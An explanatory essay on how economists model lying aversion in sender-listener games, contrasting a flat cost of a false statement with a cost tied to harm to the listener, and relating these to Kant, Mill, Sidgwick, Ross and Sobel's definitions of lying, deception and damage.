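# Modelling lying aversion in economic games: the cost of a false statement and the cost of its consequences for others

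## Two ways to make a lie costly in a model

Lying aversion is the reluctance to tell a lie that would pay. Economists observe it in experiments in which one person learns something in private, reports it, and earns an amount of money that depends on the report. Many participants report truthfully even though a lie would earn them more. To reproduce this behaviour, a model has to make lying costly, and there are two natural ways to do so. An unconditional lying cost attaches to the false statement itself, so the speaker bears it whatever happens afterwards. A consequence-based cost depends on how the statement affects the person who hears it, so a lie with no effect carries no cost. The two assumptions lead to the same prediction for many everyday lies, and it takes some care to find the cases where they don't.

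### The sender-listener game

The usual setting is a game with two players, a sender and a listener (most papers call the listener the receiver). Chance picks a state, which is a fact about the world, such as whether a car runs well. Only the sender learns the state. The sender chooses a message, and the listener hears it and chooses an action, which ends the game. Each player then gets a payoff, a number that represents how well things turned out for that player. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) developed the version from which much of the later theory starts. In that version, the sender's signal may be noisy, and the listener's action determines both players' payoffs.

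In that version, saying "good" or "bad" has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, and the message matters only through what the listener does after hearing it. Economists call this cheap talk. The name leads people to think that such talk must be worthless, a confusion that *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) sets out to correct. It gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm that has to place her in a demanding or an undemanding job. If an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and a less able Sally would find it stressful, she has no reason to lie and the firm has no reason to doubt her, so the firm can learn her ability from what she says. If instead the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability in either case, and the firm would learn nothing from the claim.

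To predict what players will do, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing strategy and the beliefs are consistent with the strategies. As Sobel explains in *Signaling Games* (2007), the listener calculates how likely each state is after a message from how common each state is and how often the sender uses that message in each state. If able and less able applicants all say "my ability is high", hearing it doesn't change the firm's belief.

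Cheap talk can have several equilibria, always including one in which communication fails. If the firm ignores Sally, she may as well make random noises, and if she does, the firm is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when the two sides want the same thing, because people who share a language normally start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. The babbling equilibrium is much harder to dismiss when the speaker always has such a motive.

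All of this assumes that Sally tells the truth only when it benefits her. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge in a footnote that people do not seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should, but they model a "ruthless economic Sally" for the purposes of the analysis. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) describes this assumption as a useful simplification that economists made for decades and that, until recently, hardly anyone had tested. The paper pools 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and is paid more for reporting a higher number, so nobody can tell whether an individual lied. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and the pattern held when the stakes increased 500-fold.

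That is strong evidence against ruthless Sally. It is weaker evidence about which cost her model is missing, because in most of these experiments no listener acts on the report, and a false report could hurt only the experimenter's budget. In almost a dozen of the studies, the money came from another participant and behaviour was very similar, which gives some reason to doubt that the victim's loss fully explains lying aversion. Abeler and his co-authors also find that people care about being *seen* as honest, a motive that neither cost captures. Separating the two costs properly requires an experiment with a listener who acts on the report.

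### A seller, a buyer and a bad car

*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) repeats a very simple game, each round of which can be recast as a car sale. The seller knows whether the car is good or bad and tells the buyer "good" or "bad". The buyer then buys or walks away. The seller gains 1 if the buyer buys, whatever the car's quality. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good car, loses 1 from buying a bad one and gets 0 from walking away.

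Suppose the seller is ruthless and one car in four is good. A buyer who knows nothing more expects 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 from buying, so he walks away. The seller can't change the buyer's mind by calling the car "good". If the buyer trusted the word, every seller would use it, including the three in four with a bad car. The word would then carry no information, so the buyer would again expect −0.5 and stop buying. This seller is like the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless. No car is sold, although the sale of a good one would have given the buyer and seller a combined gain of 2.

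Now make the lie costly. With an unconditional cost the seller's payoff is

*sale − c × lie*

where *sale* is 1 if the buyer buys and 0 if he doesn't, *lie* is 1 if the message is false and 0 if it is true, and *c* measures how much this particular seller minds. With a consequence-based cost it is

*sale − c × lie × harm*

where *harm* is the payoff the buyer loses because of the message: what he would have got after the message that serves him best, minus what he gets after the message the seller actually sent. Pei uses the unconditional cost in the main analysis and works through this version of the consequence-based cost in an appendix.

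Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the car is bad. If the seller admits it's bad, she makes no sale and tells no lie, so she gets 0 under either formula. If she says "good", her payoff depends on the buyer.

Suppose first that the buyer believes her. He buys, and the seller gains 1. The unconditional cost of the false statement is 0.4, which leaves her with 0.6. The consequence-based cost depends on the harm to the buyer. He ends up with −1, but after an honest "bad" he would have walked away with 0, so the lie leaves him 1 worse off. The seller's cost is therefore 0.4 × 1, and she again keeps 0.6. Since this is more than the 0 she would get by being honest, she lies under either cost.

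Suppose instead that the buyer ignores everything sellers say and does not buy. Under the unconditional cost, a seller who lies gets −0.4, so she does better to tell the truth and get 0. Under the consequence-based cost, a lie does no harm because the buyer gets 0 whatever the seller says, so the cost of lying is also 0. The seller then gets 0 whether she lies or tells the truth, and she is indifferent.

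| Seller of a bad car | Buyer believes her | Buyer ignores her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says "bad" | 0 | 0 |
| Says "good", unconditional cost | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |
| Says "good", consequence-based cost | 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 | 0 − 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

An experimenter therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts by observing harmful lies that the buyer believes, even when sellers differ in *c*. Under both formulas, a seller lies to a trusting buyer if her *c* is below 1 and tells the truth if it is above 1. If 60 per cent of sellers lie, the experimenter can conclude that about 60 per cent have a *c* below 1, but learns nothing about what *c* multiplies.

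The exact tie at 0.6 depends on the buyer's loss being 1. If a bad car cost the buyer 3, the consequence-based cost would rise to 1.2, more than the sale is worth, and the seller would tell the truth. An unconditional cost would stay at 0.4, and she would still lie. But using this difference to distinguish the two models requires comparing the same sellers, or similar ones, at a small loss and a large one. Within a single game, the modeller can always offset a larger harm with a smaller *c*. Even in that comparison, a seller who dislikes seeing other people lose money, however they come to lose it, would also respond to the larger loss, so her response would not by itself show that her cost of lying depends on the consequences.

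The buyer who ignores the seller looks like the cleaner test, because the seller can still make a false statement but it no longer affects the buyer. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines its terms using the same distinction. Whether a message is a lie does not depend on how the audience responds, but a listener who ignores the message cannot be deceived by it. In practice, though, the consequence-based cost gives only a weak prediction here, that the seller is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If sellers tell the truth to buyers who ignore them, a defender of that cost can reply that an indifferent seller may as well be honest.

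The contrast is sharper when the buyer might believe the seller but probably won't. Let *q* be the probability, as the seller sees it, that the buyer believes her and buys. If she calls a bad car "good", her expected payoff is *q* − 0.4 under the unconditional cost. The expected harm to the buyer is also *q*, so her expected payoff under the consequence-based cost is *q* − 0.4*q*, or 0.6*q*. At *q* = 0.2, lying gives −0.2 to the seller with the unconditional cost, who tells the truth, and 0.12 to the seller with the consequence-based cost, who strictly prefers to lie. Their choices differ in this way for every *q* above 0 and below 0.4. The buyer's scepticism reduces the gain from lying and the consequence-based cost in the same proportion, but it doesn't change the unconditional cost.

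The seller's own expectation of being believed matters here, and it may be wrong. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don’t People Lie More?*, put three short scenarios to 1,011 Americans. In one, a buyer asks whether a dog has travelled in the car and the seller says no. Across the scenarios, respondents thought the same answer was 19 to 26 percentage points more likely to convince if it was true. In a separate experiment, students chose between recording a true news report and a made-up one, with double pay for the made-up one. When they were paid regardless of what viewers thought, 81 per cent chose to lie, compared with 33 per cent when they were paid only if a viewer believed the video. A true report could also convince a viewer and earn money, which the truth can never do for the seller of a bad car, so these percentages don't apply directly to the seller. They do show that a large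 share of honest behaviour can come from expectations about what others will believe. An experimenter who doesn't measure those expectations may mistake their effect for a lying cost of either kind.

### What the cost stands for

The two formulas reflect two views in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an act only by its outcomes, while non-consequentialists hold that the act itself can also matter, so a lie may be wrong even if it leaves everyone as well off as the truth would have. Pei links the unconditional cost to the non-consequentialist view, and in particular to Kant, who allowed no exception for lies told out of kindness.

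The link is useful, but it joins the moral question of whether a lie is wrong to the descriptive question of whether the person who tells it bears a cost, and what that cost depends on. A person's moral view may not match the cost they feel. A seller may be convinced that a lie to an inattentive buyer wrongs nobody and still feel uncomfortable telling it. Another may fully agree with Kant that the lie is wrong and tell it anyway. Experiments can help answer the descriptive question. If every seller in a laboratory behaved as though lies to inattentive buyers had no cost, that would be a fact about sellers, and Kant could still maintain that they were all acting wrongly.

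A lying cost can come from outside penalties rather than conscience. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) read it mainly as the penalty an organisation or a court imposes for an inaccurate report. They note that American securities law has something like both a lying cost and a deception cost. The regulator can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that any investor relied on it, while damages at trial typically depend on showing that the misstatement caused a loss. Their model puts both costs into one payoff. The lying cost grows with the distance between the report and what the accepted language prescribes, and the deception cost grows with the gap between what the listener ends up believing and what the sender believes. (Pei's formula measures consequences by the buyer's money instead of the listener's beliefs.) In their setting, where the language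 is imperfect, a higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but makes reports less informative. A higher deception cost makes reports more informative but increases exaggeration, so choosing the wrong penalty could produce the opposite of the intended effect.

A modeller's work has a rough order. It begins with the moral distinction, which settles what an unconditional cost is supposed to represent and which cases would count against it. The definition of a lie comes next, because both formulas for the car seller contain the term *lie* and neither can be applied until the modeller has specified what makes a message false. The modeller then chooses whether the cost of a false statement is a flat 0.4 or grows with the size of the lie, and whether the consequences for the listener enter through money or through beliefs.

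The game can be solved only then, and solving it changes the results, because the calculations for the car took the buyer's trust as given. In equilibrium, the buyer must have a reason to trust the seller. If every seller has a cost of 0.4, every seller with a bad car would lie to a buyer who trusts her, so complete trust cannot last under either formula. Experiments come last because the solved models show where the two costs lead to different behaviour, and those are the situations worth testing.

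## What Kant and the consequentialists say about a lie that harms no one

If a buyer ignores what sellers say, a seller who calls a bad car "good" leaves him no worse off. Immanuel Kant would still have condemned her lie. A consequentialist would object only if it did harm elsewhere, for instance by damaging other buyers' trust in sellers. How well the two lying costs capture these views depends on what the philosophers argued.

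The strict view is much older than Kant. In *On Lying* (about 395), Augustine sorted lies into eight kinds by gravity. The three least grave harm no one and help somebody, like a lie that hides a man from people who want to kill him. Augustine forbade these too, because he believed that a lie kills the liar's soul and that nobody should give up eternal life to prolong someone else's life on earth. He admired Firmus, a bishop of Thagaste in North Africa, who hid a man from the emperor's officers and told them he would neither lie nor betray him. They tortured Firmus, but he did not give the man up. According to Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, the hunted man was a stock example in academic disputes by the eighteenth century, much as runaway trolleys are now.

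### Kant's answer to Benjamin Constant

In 1796 the French politician Benjamin Constant published a pamphlet that mocked "a German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing has taken refuge in our house. A German translation followed a year later. Wood (2012) recounts in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)* that the translation's apparent editor, Karl Friedrich Cramer, added a note saying Constant had told him the philosopher was Kant. Timmermann thinks the charge was unfair when Constant made it, because Kant defended an absolute ban in print only afterwards.

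Constant held that duties correspond to rights. We owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, so the householder may lie.

Kant's reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), begins by objecting to the phrase "a right to the truth". Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on anyone's will, so the truth can't be a possession that one person grants or refuses to another. Speakers do control their truthfulness, meaning whether they say what they believe. Kant then supposes that someone unjustly forces the householder to answer yes or no, so he can't stay silent or change the subject. Kant concludes that the householder has neither a right to lie nor a duty to lie to prevent the murder.

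Kant thinks a householder who lies to the murderer wrongs people in general, but not the murderer, who forces him to speak and does not deserve the truth. By lying, the householder does what he can to make people stop believing statements, and if nobody believed them, every right that rests on a contract would lose its force.

This leads Kant to reject the definition of a lie that jurists used at the time, a falsehood that harms someone else. He argues that an intentionally false declaration to another person is enough, because it always injures somebody, "if not another individual, yet mankind generally". The common claim that Kant condemned lying regardless of harm is therefore accurate only if harm means harm to a particular person. In the terms of the car sale, the jurists' definition has the form *lie × harm*, which is zero whenever the listener loses nothing, and Kant removes the harm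 factor.

Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie reviewed essay*, denies that Kant meant his claim that even an unnoticed lie injures mankind as a prediction about public confidence. As a prediction, it would be plainly false. On Wood's account, a system of rights has to let people rely on certain statements, so nobody under it can also have a right to falsify them, whether or not a given lie shakes anyone's confidence. Kant's wording supports this reading. He writes that such a lie does wrong "formally, though not materially", meaning that it breaks the principle without taking anything from anybody. He considers this worse than an injustice to one person, which need not involve any principle.

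The argument seems weak even on this reading, because a society could announce that householders may lie to murderers without reducing anyone's trust in sales contracts.

Timmermann calls the contract argument "woefully inadequate" and adds that it wasn't original to Kant. The Göttingen theologian Johann David Michaelis had published it in 1750.

Kant also holds liars, but not those who tell the truth, responsible for whatever follows from what they say. Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, not knowing that the friend has just slipped away. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant thinks a court could justly hold the householder responsible for the death, however unforeseeable it was. If he had said what he believed to be true, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. If instead the householder tells the truth and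 the murderer finds his victim, no court can blame him. The truth harmed the friend only by accident and did not wrong him, because the householder was not free to say anything else.

### Lying as a wrong to oneself

The 1797 essay concerns law. Kant's ethical writings contain two other arguments, and they bear more directly on the seller whom nobody believes.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks whether someone short of money may promise to repay a loan without intending to. The test is whether the borrower could want everyone in his position to do the same. He couldn't, because nobody would then believe such promises and his own would not get him the loan. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes this contradiction to be practical. Lies usually work because most people in that situation are telling the truth, so the liar depends on a practice he exempts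 himself from.

Buyers in the car market ignore the word "good" for a similar reason. But game theorists use that result to predict how self-interested sellers will behave, while Kant uses his test to judge whether lying is permissible, and it rules out the lie even for a seller who could get away with it.

On Korsgaard's reading, though, Kant's universal law test gives little reason to condemn a lie that had no chance of working. A seller who falsely says "good" to a buyer who ignores all sellers' claims gains nothing from other sellers' honesty. She therefore loses nothing if they all copy her, and Kant needs another argument to condemn her.

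He supplies it in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he treats lying first of all as a violation of a duty to oneself. Bacin (2013), in *The Perfect Duty to Oneself Merely as a Moral Being (TL 6:428-437)*, goes through the passage closely. Kant there denies that harm to others is what makes lying a vice, and denies that harmlessness gives anyone permission to lie. Liars deserve blame even when the lie turns out well for the person who hears it. Damage to the liar's own reputation doesn't matter morally either, and Kant calls it a mere error in prudence. (He would have said the same of the wish to look honest, which Abeler and his co-authors found in their data.)

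Bacin reads Kant as objecting to the liar's insincerity. Liars present a false version of themselves because they act on a policy they couldn't admit to their own conscience, and this makes them contemptible in their own eyes. One of Kant's examples is a man who talks himself into professing belief in a divine judge because it seems prudent. He hurts nobody, and what he professes might be true.

The same book contains a case similar to that of the murderer. A servant follows orders and tells a caller that his master is not at home. The master slips away and commits a crime that the guard sent to arrest him would have prevented, and Kant holds the servant partly to blame. Wood suggests that Constant based his murderer example on this case, but that is hard to reconcile with the dates, since Constant's pamphlet came out a year before the book.

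### How strict was Kant?

Korsgaard argues that Kant's own tests disagree about lying to the murderer, and that the lie passes the universal test. A murderer who expects to learn anything by asking questions must suppose that the householder doesn't know what he plans to do. Lies to murderers would therefore still work if everyone adopted the policy of telling them, since each murderer would think that his own householder didn't know his plan.

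It fails another test, which requires us to treat people as ends and never merely as means. People can't agree to what someone is doing to them if they don't know what it is. Suppose a lender sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway. Korsgaard argues that she has made a gift and has not accepted the promise. The lie treats her reason as a tool even though she is content with the result, so it fails the test even if it harms no one. Korsgaard keeps this test as an ideal for dealings between people of good will and adds special principles for dealing with evil, under which a good person lies to the murderer.

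The first half of Korsgaard's argument depends on the murderer hiding his purpose. In the versions from the period that Timmermann has collected, the murderer storms in with a drawn sword. Korsgaard concedes that if murderers announced themselves, a general practice of lying to them might stop working. Her universal test also permits some less noble lies. If a philanthropist poses as a survey-taker to find deserving people and you see through the disguise, she concludes that the test can't rule out lying to get the money.

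Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door . . . One More Time*, thinks most readers have used the wrong text to interpret Kant's essay on lying to a murderer. She uses the Doctrine of Right, the half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* that deals with enforceable rights. There Kant says that people may tell others things "true and sincere or untrue and insincere", because it is up to the others whether to believe them. Words alone can't usually take away what belongs to someone. The exceptions are defamation and fraud in a contract, so a private lie that does neither violates no one's rights. On Varden's reading, Kant's essay is about how a court should treat the householder after he lies to the murderer.

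On this reading, a householder who tells the truth has no part in the crime, while one who lies helps to shape what happens next. Varden compares him to someone who gives a stranger false directions and is partly responsible when the stranger ends up in an unsafe neighbourhood and is robbed. The comparison makes the liability rule easier to follow, although the person giving directions had nobody to protect. The lie is still a wrong "in general", since even asking the way depends on people telling the truth. In her later *Kant Lexicon* entry on the essay, Varden adds that this general wrong becomes punishable when someone lies to a public authority, as in perjury, and that from the standpoint of virtue Kant never permits a lie. The legal reading therefore limits what the courts may do to the seller, but Kant would still condemn her lie.

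Wood tries to narrow Kant's ban on lying. He takes "declaration" to be a technical term for a statement that others are entitled to rely on, such as testimony or the terms of a contract. On this reading, other intentional untruths are mere falsifications, and in his lectures Kant allows a man to tell one to hide his money from a robber who has him by the throat. Wood thinks a murderer could hardly ever be entitled to a declaration. But the lectures don't settle what Kant thought in 1797. Timmermann shows that Kant's view hardened over time, and the 1797 essay forbids the lie even though the householder it describes is under unjust compulsion.

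Wood's distinction is still useful to an experimenter. If the rules of a laboratory game let the sender send any message, and the listener knows this, it is not obvious that the listener is entitled to rely on what the sender says.

Timmermann does not relax Kant's absolute ban on lying. In *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, a review of his book, Sánchez Polo (2026) reports Timmermann's worry that anyone who relaxes an absolute prohibition must either draw an arbitrary line or slide into consequentialism.

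### Mill, Sidgwick and the damage to trust

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill grants that a lie can be useful, for example to escape a moment's embarrassment. But he argues that it also does two harms the liar tends to forget. It weakens the speaker's own feeling for truthfulness, and it weakens people's ability to rely on what others tell them, which Mill regards as the main support of social well-being. Once these harms are counted, most convenient lies no longer seem worth telling. Mill still allows a lie when it is the only way to withhold a fact and withholding it spares someone a great and undeserved evil, as may happen when keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill. He wanted the limits of such exceptions defined, so that they would damage trust as little as possible.

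In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick finds it strange that, if we may kill in self-defence, we may not lie when a lie would protect us better. Once we accept that deceiving someone out of kindness is ever permissible, he sees no way to decide how far it may go except to weigh what each deception gains against the mutual trust it puts at risk.

The appeal to trust is a good reply to the complaint that consequentialists take everyday lying too lightly, but it is much weaker for a lie that nobody will ever discover. Such a lie can't reduce anyone's confidence in what people say, which leaves only its effect on the liar's own habits, and that may be tiny for a single lie. Sidgwick accepted the implication that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right, and added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet.

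Wood attacks the view with a courtroom example from Sidgwick. A witness foresees that true testimony about one fact will lead the jury to the wrong verdict. Wood suspects Sidgwick of thinking that the witness might do better to lie, though he admits that Sidgwick never quite says so. In the *Methods*, Sidgwick uses the example to show where common sense draws the line between an act and its consequences. The objection has force whatever Sidgwick meant, because no jury would believe a witness who swore to tell the truth except when a lie seemed likely to produce a more just result.

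Rule consequentialists can agree with Wood about the witness. They judge each act by the rules that would have the best effects if people generally accepted them. A rule that let witnesses lie whenever they thought it best would make testimony worthless, so the witness must tell the truth even when a lie would do some good.

The argument against a rule that permits harmless lies is that people judge badly when the lie is their own. Wood observes that people use the existence of exceptions to excuse lies that don't qualify, and he offers this in defence of moralists who, like Kant, overstate how strict the rules are. But this is a point about the effects of teaching a rule, so a rule consequentialist can use the same argument. Critics of rule consequentialism call it rule worship. They ask why the effects of other people's lies should stop you from telling a lie that you know would help and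 do no damage.

### Ross's middle position

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), rejects both Kant's absolute ban on lying and the consequentialist view that a lie should be judged only by the sum of its effects. He holds that we have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, to repair wrongs we have done and to help others. He calls these duties "prima facie", meaning that we ought to fulfil each one unless another duty outweighs it. He places truthfulness under the duty to keep promises, because he thinks anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie.

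Ross shows what this adds to consequentialism with an example about promises. Suppose keeping my promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001. A consequentialist has to say I should break it. Ross thinks the promise has a weight of its own, which one extra unit doesn't overcome, though a much larger gain might. On this view, the householder should lie to the murderer. Ross adds that a person who rightly breaks a promise still feels some compunction and owes the other party something to make up for it. He offers no formula for the weights and says we have to judge the particular case.

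### Putting the views into a payoff

| View | The false statement in the model | A lie the listener ignores | A lie that saves the friend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute ban | Not among the sender's options | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ross | A finite cost that varies with the case | Wrong, because nothing outweighs the duty | Right, though a cost remains |
| Act consequentialism | No weight of its own | Neutral, unless it affects trust | Right |
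| Rule consequentialism | Whatever weight the best rule gives it | Wrong, if the rule covers it | Right, if the rule makes an exception |

Modellers sometimes write the ban on lying as an infinite cost, which works for a single choice between a lie and the truth but fails when there is risk. A woman who opens a car dealership with one chance in a million of ever telling a lie has an expected payoff of minus infinity, the same as a dealer who lies every day, so the model can't rank one life above the other. A constraint avoids this problem by removing false messages from the seller's options. The seller then chooses among the rest, including silence where the game allows it. This also fits the case of Firmus, who found a third option. Kant's liability rule would look like a consequence-based cost in such a model, but a seller who obeys the constraint never incurs it.

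Ross's view fits the formula *sale − c × lie*, with its finite *c*, only if the benefit of lying is the kind that can justify a lie, such as saving the friend's life. Ross weighs duties against other duties, and a seller's wish for money is hardly a duty. A seller with a *c* of 0.4 who lies for a gain of 1 has given in to temptation, and Ross would not say that she did right. A single fixed *c* is also a simplification, since Ross leaves the weights to judgement.

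Act consequentialism judges the lie by the sum of its effects. If a trusting buyer takes the bad car, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1, so the sum is 0, the same as if the seller had been honest. A utilitarian who counts money as welfare and ignores any effect on trust therefore has no objection to the lie. On this view, the seller ought to tell the truth if the buyer would lose 3, because the sum would be −2, and ought to lie if the buyer would lose only 0.5.

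The consequence-based formula, *sale − c × lie × harm*, gives different answers because it is not really consequentialist. It still contains *lie*, so a true but misleading remark that cost the buyer the same money would carry no penalty for the seller. It also adds nothing for a white lie that leaves the listener better off, which a utilitarian would count as a gain. The formula is much closer to the jurists' definition of a lie that Kant rejected, which requires both a falsehood and an injury. A utilitarian would choose even the words to suit the listener. Timmermann quotes Michaelis's advice for dealing with the murderer: "Tell the truth. He will think it a lie!"

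Suppose the seller agrees with Mill that lying damages trust, and believes that every lie harms other people by an amount *t*, whatever this particular buyer does. Her payoff then contains the term −*t × lie*, which has the same form as the unconditional cost. She will tell the truth to a buyer who ignores her, just as a seller with an unconditional cost would, but for entirely consequentialist reasons. An experimenter could try to remove *t* by making sure that no one ever learns of the lie. That would address the damage to public trust, but not Mill's other worry, the effect on her own habits. Rule consequentialists complicate the distinction further, since they would want people to grow up with a dislike of lying that doesn't depend on calculating the consequences.

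### Why a finite cost is not Kant's view

Economists such as Pei cite Kant for the unconditional cost, and the formula does resemble his view in that the cost doesn't depend on the listener's loss. In other respects it is very far from Kant. A finite *c* is a price, the amount the seller must gain before she will lie. Kant held that whatever has a price can be exchanged for something of equal value, but that human dignity can't, and that a liar violates this dignity in herself. On his view, a person who lies for a gain of 1 but not for 0.3 has put a price on her dignity.

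A very large *c* doesn't solve the problem, because it still describes the wrong motive. In the *Groundwork*, Kant considers a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same because honesty is good for business, and a philanthropist who helps people because he enjoys it. Both do what duty requires, but Kant denies that either act has moral worth. A seller who tells the truth because lying would make her feel bad resembles the philanthropist, because she is choosing the option she finds more comfortable. Kant also thought experience could never establish with certainty that anyone had acted from duty alone. If a participant refuses to lie for 20 dollars, the refusal alone doesn't show whether she recognises an absolute ban on lying or has a lying cost of 25 dollars.

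The size of a measured cost also cannot show that lying is wrong. People may dislike lying because their parents punished it, because they fear exposure even when the experimenter promises anonymity, or because, as Mill hoped, their society has trained them to. Each of these would produce a real *c*. Someone brought up to feel guilty about playing cards on a Sunday would also pay to avoid it, but the amount would not show whether card games are immoral.

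## Deciding what counts as a lie

When the car seller can only say "good" or "bad", it is easy to tell whether she is lying. It is less clear what value *lie* should take in her payoff if she says the car has never let her down but has driven it only twice, or if she keeps quiet about the brakes. Sobel's article on lying and deception (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) offers definitions that settle most such cases before a modeller has to decide how much a lie lowers the seller's payoff.

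### Lie, deception and damage

Sobel begins with a language that has, for every set of states, a message whose accepted meaning is "the true state is in this set". If a car can be good, worn or bad, for example, the seller can say "it's worn" or "it's good or worn". Both players know what the messages mean, but the seller need not use them that way and the buyer need not believe them.

Write θ for the true state and *m*(A) for the message that means "the state is in A". Then:

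- *m*(A) is a lie if θ is not in A.
- *m*(A) is true if θ is in A.
- *m*(A) is the whole truth if A contains θ and nothing else.

If a seller knows a car is worn, "it's good" is a lie, "it's good or worn" is true, and "it's worn" is the whole truth. Sobel counts the vaguer answer as true, though some people would call it a lie of omission. His definition doesn't refer to the listener's reaction or anyone's payoff. It depends on what the sender believes, so a seller who sincerely thinks a worn car is good is mistaken but isn't lying. A court that punishes false statements might prefer an objective standard.

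Deception concerns beliefs, so it requires a model of what the listener will conclude from each message. Sobel rejects two simple definitions. If only messages that convince the listener that the truth is impossible were deceptive, there would be hardly any deception, and if every message that leaves some doubt were deceptive, there would be far too much. He instead compares the message with the others that the sender could have sent. A message *m* is deceptive in state θ if there is another message *n*, which leaves the true state some probability, such that

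*belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × ρ*

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. In other words, the listener ends up with the beliefs that *n* would have given him, diluted with something completely wrong. This happens when the probability of the truth shrinks by at least as large a proportion as that of every other state.

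Suppose the car is bad and the seller has three messages, which would leave the buyer with these beliefs:

| Message | Good | Worn | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *n* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *m* | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *k* | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Message *m* is deceptive because, compared with *n*, it cuts the probability of "bad" by more than half without lowering that of any other state. Message *k* also makes the truth less likely than *n* does, but it isn't deceptive, because it cuts the probability of "worn" by two-thirds and that of "bad" by only a fifth.

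Sobel also defines a stricter notion, under which a message is strongly deceptive if another message would have made the listener think the true state more likely without changing the relative probabilities of the other states. Message *m* is not strongly deceptive, because it gives "good" and "worn" probabilities in the ratio five to three, while *n* makes "worn" more likely than "good". When there are only two states, the two notions are equivalent.

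Sobel calls harm "damage" and defines a message as damaging if another message would have led the listener to an action that paid the listener more in the true state. Pei's harm factor measures the size of the same loss, whereas Sobel's definition only classifies a message as damaging or not. Sobel counts only losses caused by messages. Someone who divides ten dollars and keeps eight leaves the other person worse off than an equal split would, but this isn't damage because no message caused the loss. This lets a modeller separate a dislike of harming people with words from social preferences, which concern how much others receive, however it came about.

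Sobel matches his three notions to a classification by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Lying is a matter of locution (what someone says), deception of illocution (how the listener interprets it) and damage of perlocution (what follows from it). The match is a little loose, though Sobel's results don't depend on it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon explains that lying is not perlocutionary because it doesn't depend on producing any response or state in the hearer. Deception does depend on that, so by this standard it would be perlocutionary too.

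### Lies that deceive no one and truths that do

If every referee overstates a candidate's ability by one grade and employers know it, every letter contains a lie. But employers subtract a grade and learn exactly how able each candidate is, so the letters neither deceive nor harm them. Sobel mentions that people sometimes call this puffery. If one referee then honestly writes "good" about a good candidate, employers read it as "fair". The honest letter is deceptive, because "excellent" would have given them the right belief. Bertomeu and Cheynel make the same point about any literally true message that reaches a listener who expects bias. A referee who minds lying would therefore write "good" about this candidate, while one who minds misleading employers would write "excellent".

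True statements can mislead without any such convention. In an example that Mahon takes from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and later experiments offer participants similar statements as an alternative to lying. Under Sobel's definition, Mary has told the truth, but she has deceived John if a plain "yes" would have left him better informed.

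By Sobel's definitions, a lie neither deceives nor harms a listener who ignores it, because no other message could have improved his beliefs, however wrong they are.

Deception can also help the listener. A hiker wants to know how many litres of water to carry. The right amount is 2, and his loss is the square of his error. His guide has only two leaflets. One would make him think that 2 and 3 are equally likely, so he would pack 2.5. The other would make him think that 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, so he would pack exactly 2. The second leaflet leaves him better off, but it is deceptive by Sobel's definition because it lowers the probability he gives the truth from a half to a third and shifts probability to 1, a wrong answer.

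Sobel gives the example of a doctor who hides the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient pain. In his model, the listener's payoff depends on the state and on what the players do, but not on how the listener feels. To represent the doctor's kindness, a modeller would have to add the patient's distress to the payoff or suppose that the patient would make a bad decision if told the truth.

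### Deception in equilibrium

In equilibrium, the listener's beliefs have to fit the sender's strategy, which seems to leave no room for deception. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani took this view in a 2007 paper on costly lying. They regard deception as inducing and exploiting false beliefs, which they consider incompatible with ordinary equilibrium analysis. Sobel concludes that deception can occur in equilibrium, because he defines it for one state at a time.

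Take twelve cars, of which three are good and nine are bad. The owners of the good cars all say "good". The owners of the bad cars say "good" a third of the time and otherwise admit the truth. Buyers then hear "good" about six cars, three of them bad. A buyer who hears "good" thinks there is an even chance that the car is bad, and he is right. But the owner of a bad car who says "good" has left him with a probability of 0.5 on the truth, when an honest "bad" would have made it 1. She has deceived him. He knows that this happens with half of the cars described to him as good, and he can't tell which half. (Whether owners would actually lie a third of the time depends on their payoffs, including any lying cost.)

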